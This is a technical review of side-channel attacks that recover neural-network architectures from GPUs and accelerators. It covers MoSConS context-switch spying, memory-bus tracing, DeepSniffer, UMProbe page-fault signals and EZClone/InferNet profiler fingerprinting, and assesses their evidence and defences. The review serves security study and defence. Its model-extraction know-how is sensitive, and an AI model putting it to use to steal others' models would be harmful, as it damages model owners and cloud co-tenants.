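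A tenant who has a GPU to themselves can learn only about their own work from its counters, so this gap is less serious than it may appear. A reply in *Why profiler needs root permission?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, makes the same point about systems whose scheduler never assigns the same resources to several users at once. A university cluster that assigns each GPU to one user at a time could open the counters to all its users with little risk from this attack.

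The risk is higher where a provider runs several customers' containers on one GPU. The provider controls the host's driver, and being root inside a container doesn't automatically give a customer the rights that the driver checks. The default setting therefore stops customers from using the counters to observe each other's work. If the provider turns it off so that one customer can tune their code, all the others can read the counters too, unless the provider uses the individual permissions in the R610 drivers.

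### The cost to developers

GPU developers need the counters to find out why a kernel is slow. A trace shows how long a matrix multiplication took, but not whether the time was spent on arithmetic or waiting for memory. Nsight Compute, the main tool for finding this out, can't do so without permission to read the counters. NVIDIA specified that in the 2019 versions, an ordinary user on a restricted machine would get only an error message.

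The quickest way around the restriction is to run the program being profiled as root, but then a bug that would normally crash one process can damage the whole system, and so can malicious code in a library that the program loads. Changing the setting is safer, but the administrator has to restart the machine, or stop every program that is using the GPU and reload the driver. The Lambda customer could use the command-line profiler but wanted the graphical one, and worried that a restart would mean losing the rented machine or running up an enormous bill.

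In 2019, a bug in NVIDIA's Tesla driver 425.25 for Windows, which came with an update to CUDA 10.1, stopped even administrators from opening access to the counters through the control panel. NVIDIA offered workarounds and promised a fix in later drivers.

In a request to the Debian Linux project, *nsight-compute*, Kastner (2022) suggested lifting the default restriction automatically wherever someone installs Nsight Compute, since regular developers on such a machine would want to use it. That makes sense for a personal workstation, but on a shared server, installing the package for one developer would open the counters to everyone with an account.

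## Layer sequence from context switches (2020)

Wei, Zhang, Zhou, Li and Al Faruque presented *Leaky DNN* at the DSN conference in June 2020, 16 months after NVIDIA released its new drivers. Their attack, MoSConS, also relies on a spy that reads its own counters. It targets a network while the owner trains it, and tries to recover the order of all the layers and then the hyperparameters of each one, rather than just the size of one layer.

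The attack works under time slicing, so it does not need MPS. Naghibijouybari and colleagues had found a signal in this setting but had not measured how much a spy could learn from it. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026), a survey of such attacks, describes the spy as a cloud tenant who can run CUDA programs on the shared GPU but cannot access the victim's model or code. Another survey, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), places the spy's and victim's programs in different virtual machines.

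### What the spy finds after a switch

At the end of a time slice, the GPU performs a context switch, saving one program's state and loading the next program's. That state can be large, because the registers of an A100, which hold the numbers its threads are working on, have room for about 28 MB. When the spy resumes, it also has to reload any of its data that the victim pushed out of the caches. Both add overhead to the spy's next kernel, which shows up in its counters.

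The number of cache misses the spy has after a context switch depends on what the victim ran in the meantime. A convolution and a pooling layer, which shrinks an image by keeping one value from each small patch, leave different amounts of data in the L2 cache. A single reading is still ambiguous, because once a victim's kernel has pushed out all of the spy's data, a larger kernel can't push out any more, so two big layers may produce the same number of misses. The spy can identify layers more accurately by using several counters and the order of the readings.

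The two surveys describe the signal differently. Mohammadi and colleagues identify it as the latency that a context switch causes, which the spy records through CUPTI, while *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* identifies it as the switch's effect on performance counters. The second description fits the attack better, and the difference matters because timing alone reveals little about the dimensions of some networks.

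One example is VGG16, an image-recognition network that Mohammadi and colleagues name among their victims. Its designers usually doubled the number of filters when they halved the image's height and width, so six of its 13 convolution layers need exactly the same number of operations. The table gives the figures for one forward pass over a batch of 32 images processed together, assuming 32-bit numbers and that each input, output and weight moves to or from memory once.

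| Convolution layer of VGG16 | Image size | Filters | Operations | Memory traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 224×224 | 64 | 118 billion | 822 MB |
| 4th | 112×112 | 128 | 118 billion | 412 MB |
| 6th and 7th | 56×56 | 256 | 118 billion | 208 MB |
| 9th and 10th | 28×28 | 512 | 118 billion | 112 MB |

If arithmetic limits the speed, these layers take about the same time, although one has eight times as many filters as another. Their memory traffic, however, differs by a factor of seven. The spy can't read that traffic directly, but its own cache and memory counters might reflect the difference.

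### Getting enough readings

The spy can take a reading only when its turn comes. Suppose the GPU performs 10 trillion operations a second and the spy gets a reading after every 2 milliseconds of the victim's work. Each layer in the table then takes about 12 milliseconds in the forward pass, long enough for about six readings. The last layer of VGG16, which is fully connected and much smaller, takes about 0.03 milliseconds, so it will usually fall between two readings.

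Wei and colleagues therefore slowed the victim down. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the attacker runs several lightweight spy kernels at once, which makes the victim's layers take longer to run and gives the spy more time to sample each one.

Stretching a layer reveals more detail only if the spy makes the scheduler interrupt the victim more often, so that each turn covers less of the network. If the victim still computes for 2 milliseconds at a time and just waits longer between turns, the spy gets more readings of the same few moments. Averaging them reduces noise, but a layer that began and ended within one turn stays hidden. How well the method works on another GPU therefore depends on how that GPU's scheduler divides time among many waiting kernels, which NVIDIA can change between generations.

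The slowdown is also easy to notice, because someone training a network usually watches how many batches it completes per minute and would see if the rate fell to a fraction of its usual level. On a shared machine, they might blame another user's workload without realising that it is an attack.

The spy can collect far more readings during training than during ordinary use of a finished model. The backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass, so one training step on 32 images requires about 96 times the work of classifying a single image. On the same imaginary GPU, a training step of VGG16 takes about 300 milliseconds and a single classification takes about 3. At one reading every 2 milliseconds, the spy would get about 150 readings from the training step and one or two from the classification.

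### From readings to a list of layers

MoSConS first splits the long trace into iterations, the training steps that each process one batch. Every iteration runs the same layers in the same order, so the attacker can compare many recordings of one sequence. If a labelling method is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five iterations is right 94% of the time. Voting doesn't correct a layer that the method mislabels the same way in every iteration.

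The next step is to label each moment of the trace, for example as convolution, pooling or fully connected. Wei and colleagues used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are neural networks that read a sequence step by step and carry information forward from earlier steps. An LSTM can use context to interpret a reading that would be ambiguous by itself. To train it, the attacker needs traces with known labels, which they can get by running their own networks as the victim.

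After labelling the readings, the spy still has to group them into layers. Twelve consecutive convolution readings could come from one long layer or two shorter ones. The problem is acute in VGG16, which stacks two or three convolutions before each pooling layer, with only a brief activation step (a simple function applied to every number) between them. If the spy misses that step, two layers merge into one and the recovered network is too shallow. The backward pass offers a partial check because it goes through the same layers in reverse.

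MoSConS then corrects the sequence using rules about how people usually design networks. For example, Mohammadi and colleagues note that convolution layers typically come before pooling layers. This rule can fix a sequence that appears to start with pooling, but it can't determine how many convolutions come before each pooling layer, because two and three are both common and VGG16 uses both.

These rules also bias every result towards conventional designs. If a designer breaks one on purpose, the attack may wrongly reconstruct the unusual part of the network as a conventional one, and that part is probably the most worth stealing.

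Additional LSTMs, each trained for one kind of hyperparameter, estimate the number of neurons in fully connected layers and the size, number and stride of the filters in convolution layers, where stride is how far a filter moves at each step. The accuracy of these estimates is limited by the range of networks in the training data.

Hyperparameters can also be calculated from matrix dimensions, as Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas showed in an attack on CPUs. In *Cache Telepathy* (2020), they inferred those dimensions by monitoring the victim's matrix-multiplication routines through the cache. Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a 64 by 576 filter matrix and an input with 64 channels, the layers of numbers that make up an image inside the network. Dividing 576 by 64 gives 9, so each filter must be 3×3. The method cut the number of possible architectures for VGG16 from 5.4 trillion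 to 16. It works for designs the attacker has never seen, but it needs measurements precise enough to determine the matrix dimensions. A spy that observes only the after-effects of a context switch is unlikely to have measurements that precise.

### How much it recovered

Mohammadi and colleagues report that the attack reconstructed VGG16 and ZFNet, an older image-recognition network, "with high precision". They give no error rates, so it is unclear how closely the reconstructions matched the two networks.

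Every convolution filter in VGG16 is 3×3 with a stride of 1, so someone who always guessed those values, without taking any measurements, would be right for all 13 convolution layers. ZFNet is a better test because its first layer has 7×7 filters and its second has 5×5, both with a stride of 2. The same guess would be right for only three of its five convolution layers. The number of filters is harder to guess in both networks, so accuracy on that number is a better measure of the attack than accuracy on filter size.

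The order of layers is the more important result. The 2018 experiment could not have recovered it, because all of its statistics except the slope stay the same when the readings are shuffled. MoSConS labels the trace moment by moment instead of picking one size from a short list, as the 2018 classifiers did, so in principle it can produce a sequence that appears nowhere in its training data. However, both victim networks have published designs and follow the conventions that the correction step relies on, so reconstructing VGG16 doesn't show that the attack would work on a secret, unconventional network.

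The attack's value against current language models is also doubtful. Mohammadi and colleagues note that most attacks of this kind target convolutional networks and that transformers remain largely unexplored. The order of steps within a transformer layer is mostly public knowledge, and the model repeats it dozens of times. The spy would have to count the repetitions exactly and estimate the width, and the design rules that help with VGG16 would help little with either task.

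### Dependence on readable counters

NVIDIA now restricts access to the counters by default, which stops MoSConS in its original form. The attack works only if the machine has an old driver or an administrator has reopened the counters, even if only through the `profiler-context` permission.

The restriction doesn't affect timing, so a version of the attack that used only latency, without counters, would still be possible. It might find where one long operation ends and another begins, but the equal running times in VGG16 suggest it would do much worse at recovering hyperparameters.

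Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) later extracted layer sequences from optimized networks on GPUs. Mohammadi and colleagues describe this method as relying on signals such as timing variations during inference, when a finished model is being used. This is some evidence that layer order can leak without a long training run. The work did not repeat MoSConS or show that the counters of newer GPUs still carry traces of a context switch.

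Two of the defences in Mohammadi and colleagues' survey are meant to work against context-switch attacks. One is balanced logic, a way of designing chips so that the same number of bits switches whatever the data. This seems unlikely to help, because it evens out power consumption, but a convolution would still displace more of the spy's data than a small fully connected layer, and the spy's counters would still record the misses.

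Dummy operations, the other defence, are more plausible. The victim runs useless extra work so that the spy sees layers that don't exist. A convincing dummy has to leave the same traces as a real layer, so it takes about as much computation. A fake copy of one of the large convolutions in VGG16 would add about 12% to the forward pass. The victim would also have to run the dummies throughout training and be careful about varying them between iterations, because a spy who compares iterations could discard whatever doesn't repeat.

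## Layer dimensions from memory traffic

MoSConS needs a program running on the victim's GPU, but an attacker with physical access to the hardware can instead tap the wires between the processor and its memory. Even if the data is encrypted, the attacker can record which address the processor uses, when, and whether it is reading or writing, because the memory needs an address for every access.

Hua, Zhang and Suh showed how much an attacker can learn from such a record in *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-Channel Information Leaks* (2018). They targeted accelerators, chips designed specifically to run neural networks. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the victim models as encrypted. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava explain in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* that the attacker is a customer who runs the model on their own processor.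 The attacker knows the model's inputs and outputs but can't look inside the chip.

### Finding the layers and their volumes

An accelerator of this kind processes a network one layer at a time. It reads the layer's input and weights from memory, computes the output and writes it back. The next layer reads that output as its input, so the first read from an address the processor has already written to marks the start of a new layer. The attacker looks for that read and counts the addresses written up to that point to get the size of the output. Weights are easy to recognise because a finished model only reads them.

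The attacker now has the input, weight and output volumes for each layer. For a fully connected layer, these are enough to recover both dimensions. Suppose each number takes four bytes and the processor, handling one image at a time, writes 4,000 bytes and reads 16,384,000 bytes of weights. The layer then has 4,000 / 4 = 1,000 outputs and 16,384,000 / 4 = 4,096,000 weights. Every output has one weight for every input, so there are 4,096,000 / 1,000 = 4,096 inputs.

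The input volume, 16,384 bytes, confirms the answer. Multiplying it by the output volume and dividing by the weight volume gives the bytes per number, here 4, which lets the attacker check the number format. Many layers also add a learned constant, called a bias, to each output. That would raise the weight count to 4,097,000 and suggest 4,097 inputs, but the input volume corresponds to only 4,096.

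*Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023) uses the same relationship to identify a layer's type. If the number of weights equals the number of inputs times the number of outputs, the layer is fully connected. A convolution has far fewer weights because it applies the same filter at many positions.

### Why a convolution has several solutions

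Take an input that is *w* numbers wide and high, with *c* channels, and a layer with *k* filters of size *f* by *f*. The output is *v* wide and high and has *k* channels. The attacker can write down three equations:

- number of weights = *f*² × *c* × *k*
- size of output = *v*² × *k*
- *v* = (*w* − *f* + 2*p*) / *s* + 1, rounded down

Here *s* is the stride and *p* is the padding, the width of the border of zeros that many layers add around their input. The attacker knows *w* and *c* from the previous layer, which leaves five unknowns in three equations. Pooling adds more unknowns, because the accelerator writes its output to memory only after pooling. Still, only a few solutions remain, because all the values must be whole numbers and Liu and colleagues add limits that any sensible design obeys, such as a stride no larger than the filter.

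The first layer of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, shows how much those solutions can differ. Its input is a 227×227 image with three colour channels. All three designs below have 34,848 weights and write 69,984 numbers to memory.

| Filters | Stride | Padding | Pooling | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 of size 11×11 (the real design) | 4 | 0 | 3×3, stride 2 | 27×27, 96 channels |
| 96 of size 11×11 | 4 | 0 | 2×2, stride 2 | 27×27, 96 channels |
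| 24 of size 22×22 | 4 | 4 | None | 54×54, 24 channels |

Hua, Zhang and Suh also used execution time, but that would hardly help here because the real convolution needs about 105 million multiplications and the one with 24 filters needs about 102 million. An attacker could reject 22×22 filters because they are rare, but both pooling sizes are common.

Each solution for one layer fixes the input of the next, so the attacker has to follow every branch and drop those that lead to a contradiction. Weerasena and Mishra report that the 2018 attack left 24 possible structures for AlexNet. Liu and colleagues ran their own version on simulated memory traces of four small networks and found 4, 6, 1 and 8 candidates. The number of candidates doesn't simply grow with depth, since a seven-layer network had one and a four-layer network had four.

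To choose among the candidates, the attacker trains each one and keeps the most accurate. This takes training data and up to 24 training runs for AlexNet. It also selects the design that works best for the attacker, which may not be the victim's. Liu and colleagues accept this because the attacker still ends up with an accurate classifier, but for someone who wants to know how a competitor built its model, it is a weaker result. (In a second stage, Hua, Zhang and Suh recovered weights too, using accelerators that skip zeros.)

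Measurements inside the chip can remove the ambiguity. Weerasena and Mishra studied accelerators that keep each weight in place until they have finished every calculation with it. On such a chip, an attacker can find the output width *v* by counting the clock cycles until the first pattern of input reads recurs. The output volume then gives *k*, and the weight volume gives *f*. Weerasena and Mishra recovered a single structure for each of four networks, including AlexNet and VGG16.

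Their attacker has to reach connections within the chip, either with microscopic probes or with a malicious circuit added during design or manufacture. They suggest performance counters as an alternative for an attacker who controls the accelerator's firmware or the host's operating system. Many of the measurements are counts of reads and writes, which a counter can supply without probing.

### Why GPUs are harder to read

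A GPU's L2 cache breaks the assumption that all of a layer's data crosses the memory bus. The 4,000-byte output in the example above would take up less than 1% of a K40's cache. It could stay there until the next layer reads it, and the read that marks the layer boundary would then never reach the bus.

The software also makes it hard for an observer of the bus to count the layers, let alone determine their sizes. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) reports that a typical network launches between 65 and 1,500 kernels. A single convolution can take more than ten kernels, and cuDNN chooses among seven ways of computing it at runtime. Some kernels also use scratch memory that holds neither weights nor layer outputs.

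The following year, Hu, Liang and colleagues published a revised version of the attack under its final name, *DeepSniffer*. Hua, Zhang and Suh's 2018 method worked out the layer sizes first and inferred the layer types from them. *DeepSniffer* instead identifies the sequence of layer types first, then finds the connections, and estimates the sizes last, so an error in a size can't affect the sequence.

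### Recognising layers as speech software recognises words

The CPU sends messages over the PCIe link when it launches a kernel, and the GPU reports back when the kernel finishes. An observer of the link can therefore time each kernel and assign the memory traffic in that period to it. DeepSniffer describes each kernel by up to five features:

- its execution time
- the volume it reads from memory
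- the volume it writes
- the ratio of its input to its output, taking the previous kernel's writes as its input
- its dependency distance, meaning how many kernels back the attacker has to go to find the earliest one whose output it uses

Some layers are easy to tell apart this way. Pooling writes less than it reads, while an addition that ends a skip connection uses data from several kernels earlier. Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's output, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are harder to distinguish because both write as many numbers as they read. A classifier that processed one kernel at a time got 30% of them wrong on average, and more than half in deeper networks.

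Hu and colleagues reduced these errors with a method from speech recognition. Speech software converts many short slices of sound into a much shorter series of letters. An LSTM estimates which letter each slice might represent, and a decoder called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) merges repeated labels and searches for the most probable overall sequence. DeepSniffer applies this method to kernels instead of sound slices and outputs layers instead of letters.

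As in MoSConS, the LSTM uses context to resolve ambiguous readings. It can learn, for example, that a fully connected layer rarely directly follows a convolution, because both are linear operations and designers normally put an activation between them. As the random networks grew more complex, the single-kernel classifier's error rate rose from 18% to 50%, whereas the error rate with context rose only from 6.5% to 10.4%.

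Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks, trained DeepSniffer's model on 80% of them and checked it on the rest. They then tested it on well-known networks. DeepSniffer thus reconstructs an architecture instead of picking one from a candidate set. The random networks still consist of conventional blocks, such as a convolution followed by ReLU and perhaps pooling, so the model has the same bias towards ordinary designs as MoSConS.

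The error rate is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the predicted sequence into the true one, divided by the length of the true sequence.

| Network | Features available | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Times and volumes | 1.7% |
| AlexNet | Times and volumes | 2.0% |
| ResNet34 | Times, volumes and addresses | 4.0% |
| ResNet101 | Times, volumes and addresses | 6.7% |
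| ResNet152 | Times, volumes and addresses | 6.8% |
| NASNet-Large | Times, volumes and addresses | 14.4% |

These error rates are low, but they still produce many mistakes because the sequences are long. ResNet152 has more than 500 steps, counting every normalization, activation and addition, so an error rate of 6.8% means about 35 mistakes. An attacker could repair many of them by hand, because a ResNet repeats the same few blocks and a mistake in one copy stands out. NASNet-Large, designed by an automated search, has a more complicated structure, and its error rate was more than twice as high.

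Knowing the addresses improved the sequence only slightly. On random networks with both skip connections and merging branches, it lowered the error rate from 12% to 10%.

Hu and colleagues suggested that owners could make the kernel sequence harder to interpret by compiling their networks with TVM, a compiler that rearranges and merges operations. That now looks like weak protection, because *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) recovered layer sequences from TVM-optimized networks.

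### Connections and sizes

Addresses matter more for the connections between layers. During inference, the GPU writes layer outputs but not the weights or the input image, so any data it writes and later reads must have passed from one layer to another. DeepSniffer compares the addresses each layer reads with those that earlier layers wrote, and counts any overlap as a connection. A partial record is enough because one shared stretch of memory reveals the connection. Without addresses, the attacker can only join the layers in a simple chain, which is right for VGG19 but wrong for any ResNet.

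Frameworks such as PyTorch reuse memory once a layer's output is no longer needed, so two unrelated layers may write to the same addresses. DeepSniffer's published rule checks each layer against all earlier ones, so it could report false connections unless the attacker considers only the latest write to each address.

Hu and colleagues estimated layer sizes from the ReLU steps. More than 98% of a ReLU's reads missed the cache, so the volume it read from memory was almost exactly the size of the previous layer's output. They estimated the first such output in ResNet18 at 803,008 numbers, and the true figure is 802,816. Their smallest estimates for that network were about 1% too high. Fully connected layers were harder to measure this way because their small outputs can stay in the cache, so the researchers used those layers' own read volumes instead.

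An accurate total doesn't give the individual dimensions. The 802,816 numbers could form 64 channels of 112×112, which is correct, or 256 channels of 56×56. DeepSniffer assumes square images and a stride of 1, tries common filter sizes and chooses at random among the combinations that fit. Hu and colleagues say they don't aim for exact dimensions. DeepSniffer is therefore good evidence that GPU memory traffic reveals the order of layers, but much weaker evidence that it reveals their widths.

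### Using the result to fool the victim

Hu and colleagues next tested whether such an imperfect copy was useful. An adversarial example is an input with small changes, barely visible to a person, that make a classifier give a wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong answer it gives. An attacker who can't see inside the victim model can train substitute models and design changes that fool them, in the hope that the same changes will fool the victim. This works better when the substitutes resemble the victim.

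The researchers tried to fool a victim ResNet18 with 1,000 images from ten ImageNet classes. In each test they used four substitute networks together. For the extracted version, they trained four networks with the recovered layer sequence and different randomly chosen dimensions, none of which matched the victim's.

| Substitute models | Targeted success |
|---|---|
| Mixed: SqueezeNet, Inception, AlexNet and DenseNet | 14.6% |
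| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| ResNet family (34, 50, 101 and 152) | 43% |
| Extracted architecture | 75.9% |

The paper reports that knowing the architecture raised the success rate from between 14.6% and 25.5% to 75.9%. The ResNet row shows that much of the gain comes from knowing the family alone. In another test, with one pair of classes, randomly chosen substitutes succeeded 17% of the time on average and 34% at best, and every random set that exceeded 20% included a ResNet.

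The comparison also leaves out the attacker's simplest option, which is to identify the model as ResNet18 from a list of public designs and train substitutes with the same architecture and dimensions. Those substitutes would probably have worked at least as well as the reconstruction. DeepSniffer's advantage would be against a design that isn't on any list, and this test didn't include one.

### Page faults in unified memory

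In *Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction* (2022), Wang, Zeng and colleagues obtained similar information from data transfers between the CPU and the GPU. A program normally copies its data to the GPU before starting work. With unified memory, the CPU and GPU share one set of addresses, and the driver moves data only when needed. If a kernel touches a page (a fixed-size block of memory) that isn't on the GPU, it triggers a page fault, and the driver fetches the page over PCIe.

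Their attack, UMProbe, uses the delay from page faults, the time spent moving pages and the amount of data moved. These differ by layer type in Darknet, the framework they studied:

| Layer | Page faults | Data moved to the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, fully connected | Yes | Yes |
| Pooling, skip connection | Yes | No |
| Batch normalization, activation | No | No |

A convolution first touches new memory for its output, which causes faults but transfers no data because the memory is still empty. It then touches its weights, which the driver must move from the CPU. Pooling needs an output but no weights. Normalization and activation overwrite the previous layer's output, which is already on the GPU.

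The amount of data moved for a convolution was almost equal to the size of its filters. This gives the attacker the value of *f*² × *c* × *k*, the weight volume that Hua, Zhang and Suh read from the memory bus. The measurement should be less exact for small layers because the driver moves whole pages.

Wang and colleagues found that some older signals worked poorly under unified memory. They scored each signal by dividing its variation between layers by its variation over ten runs of the same model. The amount of data moved scored 437. The kernel's execution time scored only 17 because it now includes waiting for pages. The volume read from GPU memory, which DeepSniffer uses to estimate sizes, scored 2.6, the lowest of the eight signals.

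UMProbe uses an LSTM with a CTC decoder, as DeepSniffer does. On eight networks, either page-fault delay or the amount of data moved alone gave only about 50% accuracy. All three new signals together did much better, reaching at least 80% on the smaller networks. Counts of L2 cache reads and writes did about as well as those three, and combining all the signals raised average accuracy to about 95%, an error rate of 5% by DeepSniffer's measure. The cache counts helped most with normalization and activation, which cause no page faults.

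The attacker may have only a brief opportunity. Once the weights are on the GPU, later runs don't have to fetch them again unless the GPU has run out of memory and moved them out, so the attacker would normally have to watch the first run after the model loads. Wang and colleagues also had to rewrite Darknet to use unified memory because they knew of no public models that did, so it is unclear how many real systems were exposed.

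### Performance counters in place of a probe

In both GPU experiments, the researchers ran the victim model themselves and read the GPU's performance counters to imitate what a probe would record, instead of tapping the wires.

| Attack | Access required | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Hua, Zhang and Suh's method, as tested by Liu and colleagues | Memory bus | Simulated memory traces |
| DeepSniffer on simple chains | Electromagnetic readings, or these plus a spy program for timing | Counters on a Tesla K40 |
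| DeepSniffer on branching networks | PCIe link and memory bus | Counters on a Tesla K40 |
| UMProbe with all signals | PCIe link, plus a spy program for cache activity | Counters on a Titan RTX |

Counters give clean totals for each kernel, while a probe may miss traffic or assign it to the wrong kernel. Hu and colleagues tested part of this difference by adding random noise to the features. Raising the noise from 5% to 30% increased the average error rate from 8% to 16%, so the method tolerates imprecise volumes fairly well. The test didn't cover kernels that the observer misses entirely. UMProbe's 95% result is probably optimistic because it used counters for the cache signals, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a spy program measured cache activity with about 90% accuracy.

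The evidence for recovering connections is even weaker. Hu and colleagues describe the counters as their source for execution times and volumes, but recovering connections also requires memory addresses, which counters don't record. They argue that tapping addresses is practical because bus-snooping tools already exist and addresses change more slowly than data on the K40's type of memory. The K40's memory is in separate chips on the circuit board, while the A100's is in the same package as the GPU, which makes it much harder to tap, though the PCIe link is still accessible.

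Using counters as a substitute also shows that someone who can read them for the victim's kernels can get the times and volumes without a probe. Hu and colleagues suggest feeding counter readings to DeepSniffer when an attacker can get them. This would work for someone who has a copy of the program and permission to read the counters, but not for a co-tenant, who can read counters only for their own kernels. Even on a locked-down device, NVIDIA's driver setting doesn't stop a tap outside the GPU.

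## Model identity from summary profiles

A profiler lists a program's kernels by name, so an attacker with a copy of the victim's program may not need memory volumes or addresses. In *EZClone*, O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2023) identified 36 image models using only the summary that nvprof produces after a run. With Anwar and Raza, they later extended the attack to more models under the name InferNet. Both versions choose from a set of candidate models without using the order of the kernels.

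### What the summary keeps

nvprof prints a summary by default, according to OLCF's *NVIDIA Profilers* (2019), training slides from the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Besides the call counts and times for each kernel, it gives the kernel's share of GPU time and has similar lines for the CUDA functions that the program calls from the CPU. An option adds the GPU's clock speeds, temperature, power and fan speed. In the InferNet experiments, a full summary listed about 15 kernels and 30 functions.

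The call counts can reveal how many layers a model has. When O'Brien Weiss and colleagues ran GoogLeNet ten times, the batch normalization kernel ran 570 times, or 57 times per inference. PyTorch's GoogLeNet has 57 convolution layers, each followed by a normalization step.

Memory copies are just as regular. Anwar and colleagues recorded 302 copies from the CPU to the GPU for RoBERTa. The large RoBERTa model in PyTorch stores its weights in 292 arrays, 12 for each of its 24 layers and four for the input stage, and the ten test inputs would account for the rest. RoBERTa's copies took 74 times as long as GoogLeNet's (286 milliseconds against 3.9), and it has about 59 times as many weights (355 million against 6 million). Copying time therefore gives a rough estimate of a model's total size.

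The kernel names also differ between the two models. Besides its convolution kernel, GoogLeNet spent 14% of its GPU time in a matrix multiplication with 32 by 32 tiles. RoBERTa, whose matrices are larger, used tiles of 128 by 64 and 128 by 128. Names can also distinguish models in the same family. GoogLeNet's main kernel uses the Winograd method, a shortcut for convolutions with small filters. InceptionV3, a later design, spent 39% of its time in a kernel that computes convolutions with fast Fourier transforms.

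### Sixty models on one card

Anwar and colleagues list 90 models from 21 families. PyTorch supplies 56 image models and four language models, and TensorFlow supplies 24 image models and six language models. Because 23 image models appear in both frameworks, the list has 67 distinct entries. The researchers used a Tesla T4 on Google's Colab service and a Quadro RTX 8000, a workstation card, in their own server. On each card they planned 20 profiles per model, each covering ten inferences on an input of zeros.

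The headline accuracy of 100% comes from the 60 PyTorch models. The researchers trained seven kinds of classifier on three quarters of the profiles and tested them on the rest. The table gives the test accuracy of two of these classifiers for different parts of the summary. Random guessing would be right 1.7% of the time.

| Part of the summary | Number of features | Random forest | Nearest neighbours |
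|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 849 | 100% | 96.0% |
| Kernels | 447 | 100% | 98.8% |
| CUDA function calls | 375 | 100% | 66.4% |
| Only which entries are present | 68 | 52.4% | 55.5% |
| Clock, temperature, power and fan | 27 | 61.3% | 47.3% |

The function-call result suggests that deleting the kernel names before sharing a summary would not protect the model. The CPU launches every kernel, so the number of launches also depends on the architecture. Ten inferences took 2,370 launches for GoogLeNet and 3,250 for RoBERTa.

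The device readings are weaker evidence. The random forest used them to classify every training profile correctly but only 61.3% of the test profiles, and Anwar and colleagues attribute the drop to chance correlations with conditions during the run. Even 61.3% may be too high. If the researchers recorded all the profiles of one model in a row, the card's temperature would be similar throughout, and the classifier could use it to recognise the recording session instead of the model.

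The researchers left out memory operations and ranked the kernel features by repeatedly discarding the least useful ones. With only the top three, the random forest, naive Bayes and two other classifiers still reached about 100% accuracy. Two of the three were the total and average times of `volta_sgemm_128x64_tn`, the busier of RoBERTa's two main kernels, and the third was the total time of a kernel that adds up partial results. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues had also needed only three features, but theirs came from a comparison kernel, a normalization kernel and a convolution kernel, so no single kernel seems to be essential.

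Three numbers can separate dozens of models because a program running alone on a GPU takes almost the same time on every run. For five of the seven classifiers, one training profile per model worked as well as 20, so an attacker can add a model to the list with one or two minutes of profiling. This consistency also makes the 100% result less impressive, because the test profiles were further runs of the same programs on the same card. The result shows that the profiles are repeatable, but it is little evidence that the attack would work on a victim that differs from the attacker's copy.

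The evidence for language models is limited. The four PyTorch language models are RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, each in two sizes. At each size, the two models have the same layers and differ mainly in vocabulary, so the four represent only two transformer designs. The six TensorFlow language models, which include GPT-2 and Gemma, don't appear in any reported test. The paper's claim of 100% accuracy over 90 models therefore goes beyond its results.

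Some of the exact figures also look doubtful. The random forest's accuracy from device readings was 60.0% in *EZClone* and 61.3% in InferNet, even though the number of candidate models had grown from 36 to 60, which should make the task harder. The other test accuracies in this experiment also stayed within two percentage points of the earlier ones, despite a different GPU and a newer version of PyTorch. In five places, InferNet reports a classifier's top-five accuracy as lower than its top-one accuracy, which is impossible if both figures describe the same predictions. The basic finding doesn't depend on these details, since the call counts follow from the architecture, but small differences between classifiers shouldn't be treated as reliable.

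### Modified and pruned models

A company that adapts a public model often replaces its last layer and retrains it. To imitate this, Anwar and colleagues trained their classifiers on image models with 1,000 output classes and tested them on versions with ten. With the 25 best kernel features, five of the seven classifiers identified every model.

Using all of the roughly 450 kernel features made most of the classifiers worse. Logistic regression fell from 100% to 58.7%, and only the random forest stayed at 100%. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues had seen the same effect and suggested that a smaller last layer changes some of the kernel measurements, causing errors in classifiers that rely on them. An attacker who expects the victim model to be modified would therefore do better with fewer features.

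The researchers also pruned half of the weights from the models, and the random forest and naive Bayes still identified every model. This test was easier than it sounds, because the pruning set individual weights to zero without making any matrix smaller. As O'Brien Weiss and colleagues note, PyTorch doesn't skip the zeros, so the GPU does the same work. Pruning whole filters would change the sizes of the layers and possibly the kernels. Neither paper tests this kind of pruning, or any model whose width or depth differs from the public version.

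### Transfer to another GPU or framework

Accuracy fell sharply when the training and test profiles came from different cards or frameworks. The table shows the two classifiers that did best overall. "Family" means the classifier identified the right family, such as ResNet, even if it picked the wrong model within it.

| Training profiles | Test profiles | Naive Bayes | Random forest | Naive Bayes, family | Random forest, family |
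|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 8000 | T4 | 71.4% | 42.5% | 96.7% | 81.4% |
| T4 | RTX 8000 | 74.6% | 45.3% | 96.3% | 59.7% |
| PyTorch | TensorFlow | 58.2% | 51.6% | 80.0% | 91.0% |
| TensorFlow | PyTorch | 64.1% | 41.1% | 78.3% | 66.9% |
| Both frameworks | Both frameworks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The random forest made no errors on a single card but was wrong more than half the time on the other one. The GoogLeNet profiles suggest this was because the classifiers relied on kernel times, which differed between the cards. A Winograd kernel ran 190 times in both profiles, but averaged 73 microseconds per call on the T4 and 29 on the RTX 8000. The PyTorch versions also differed.

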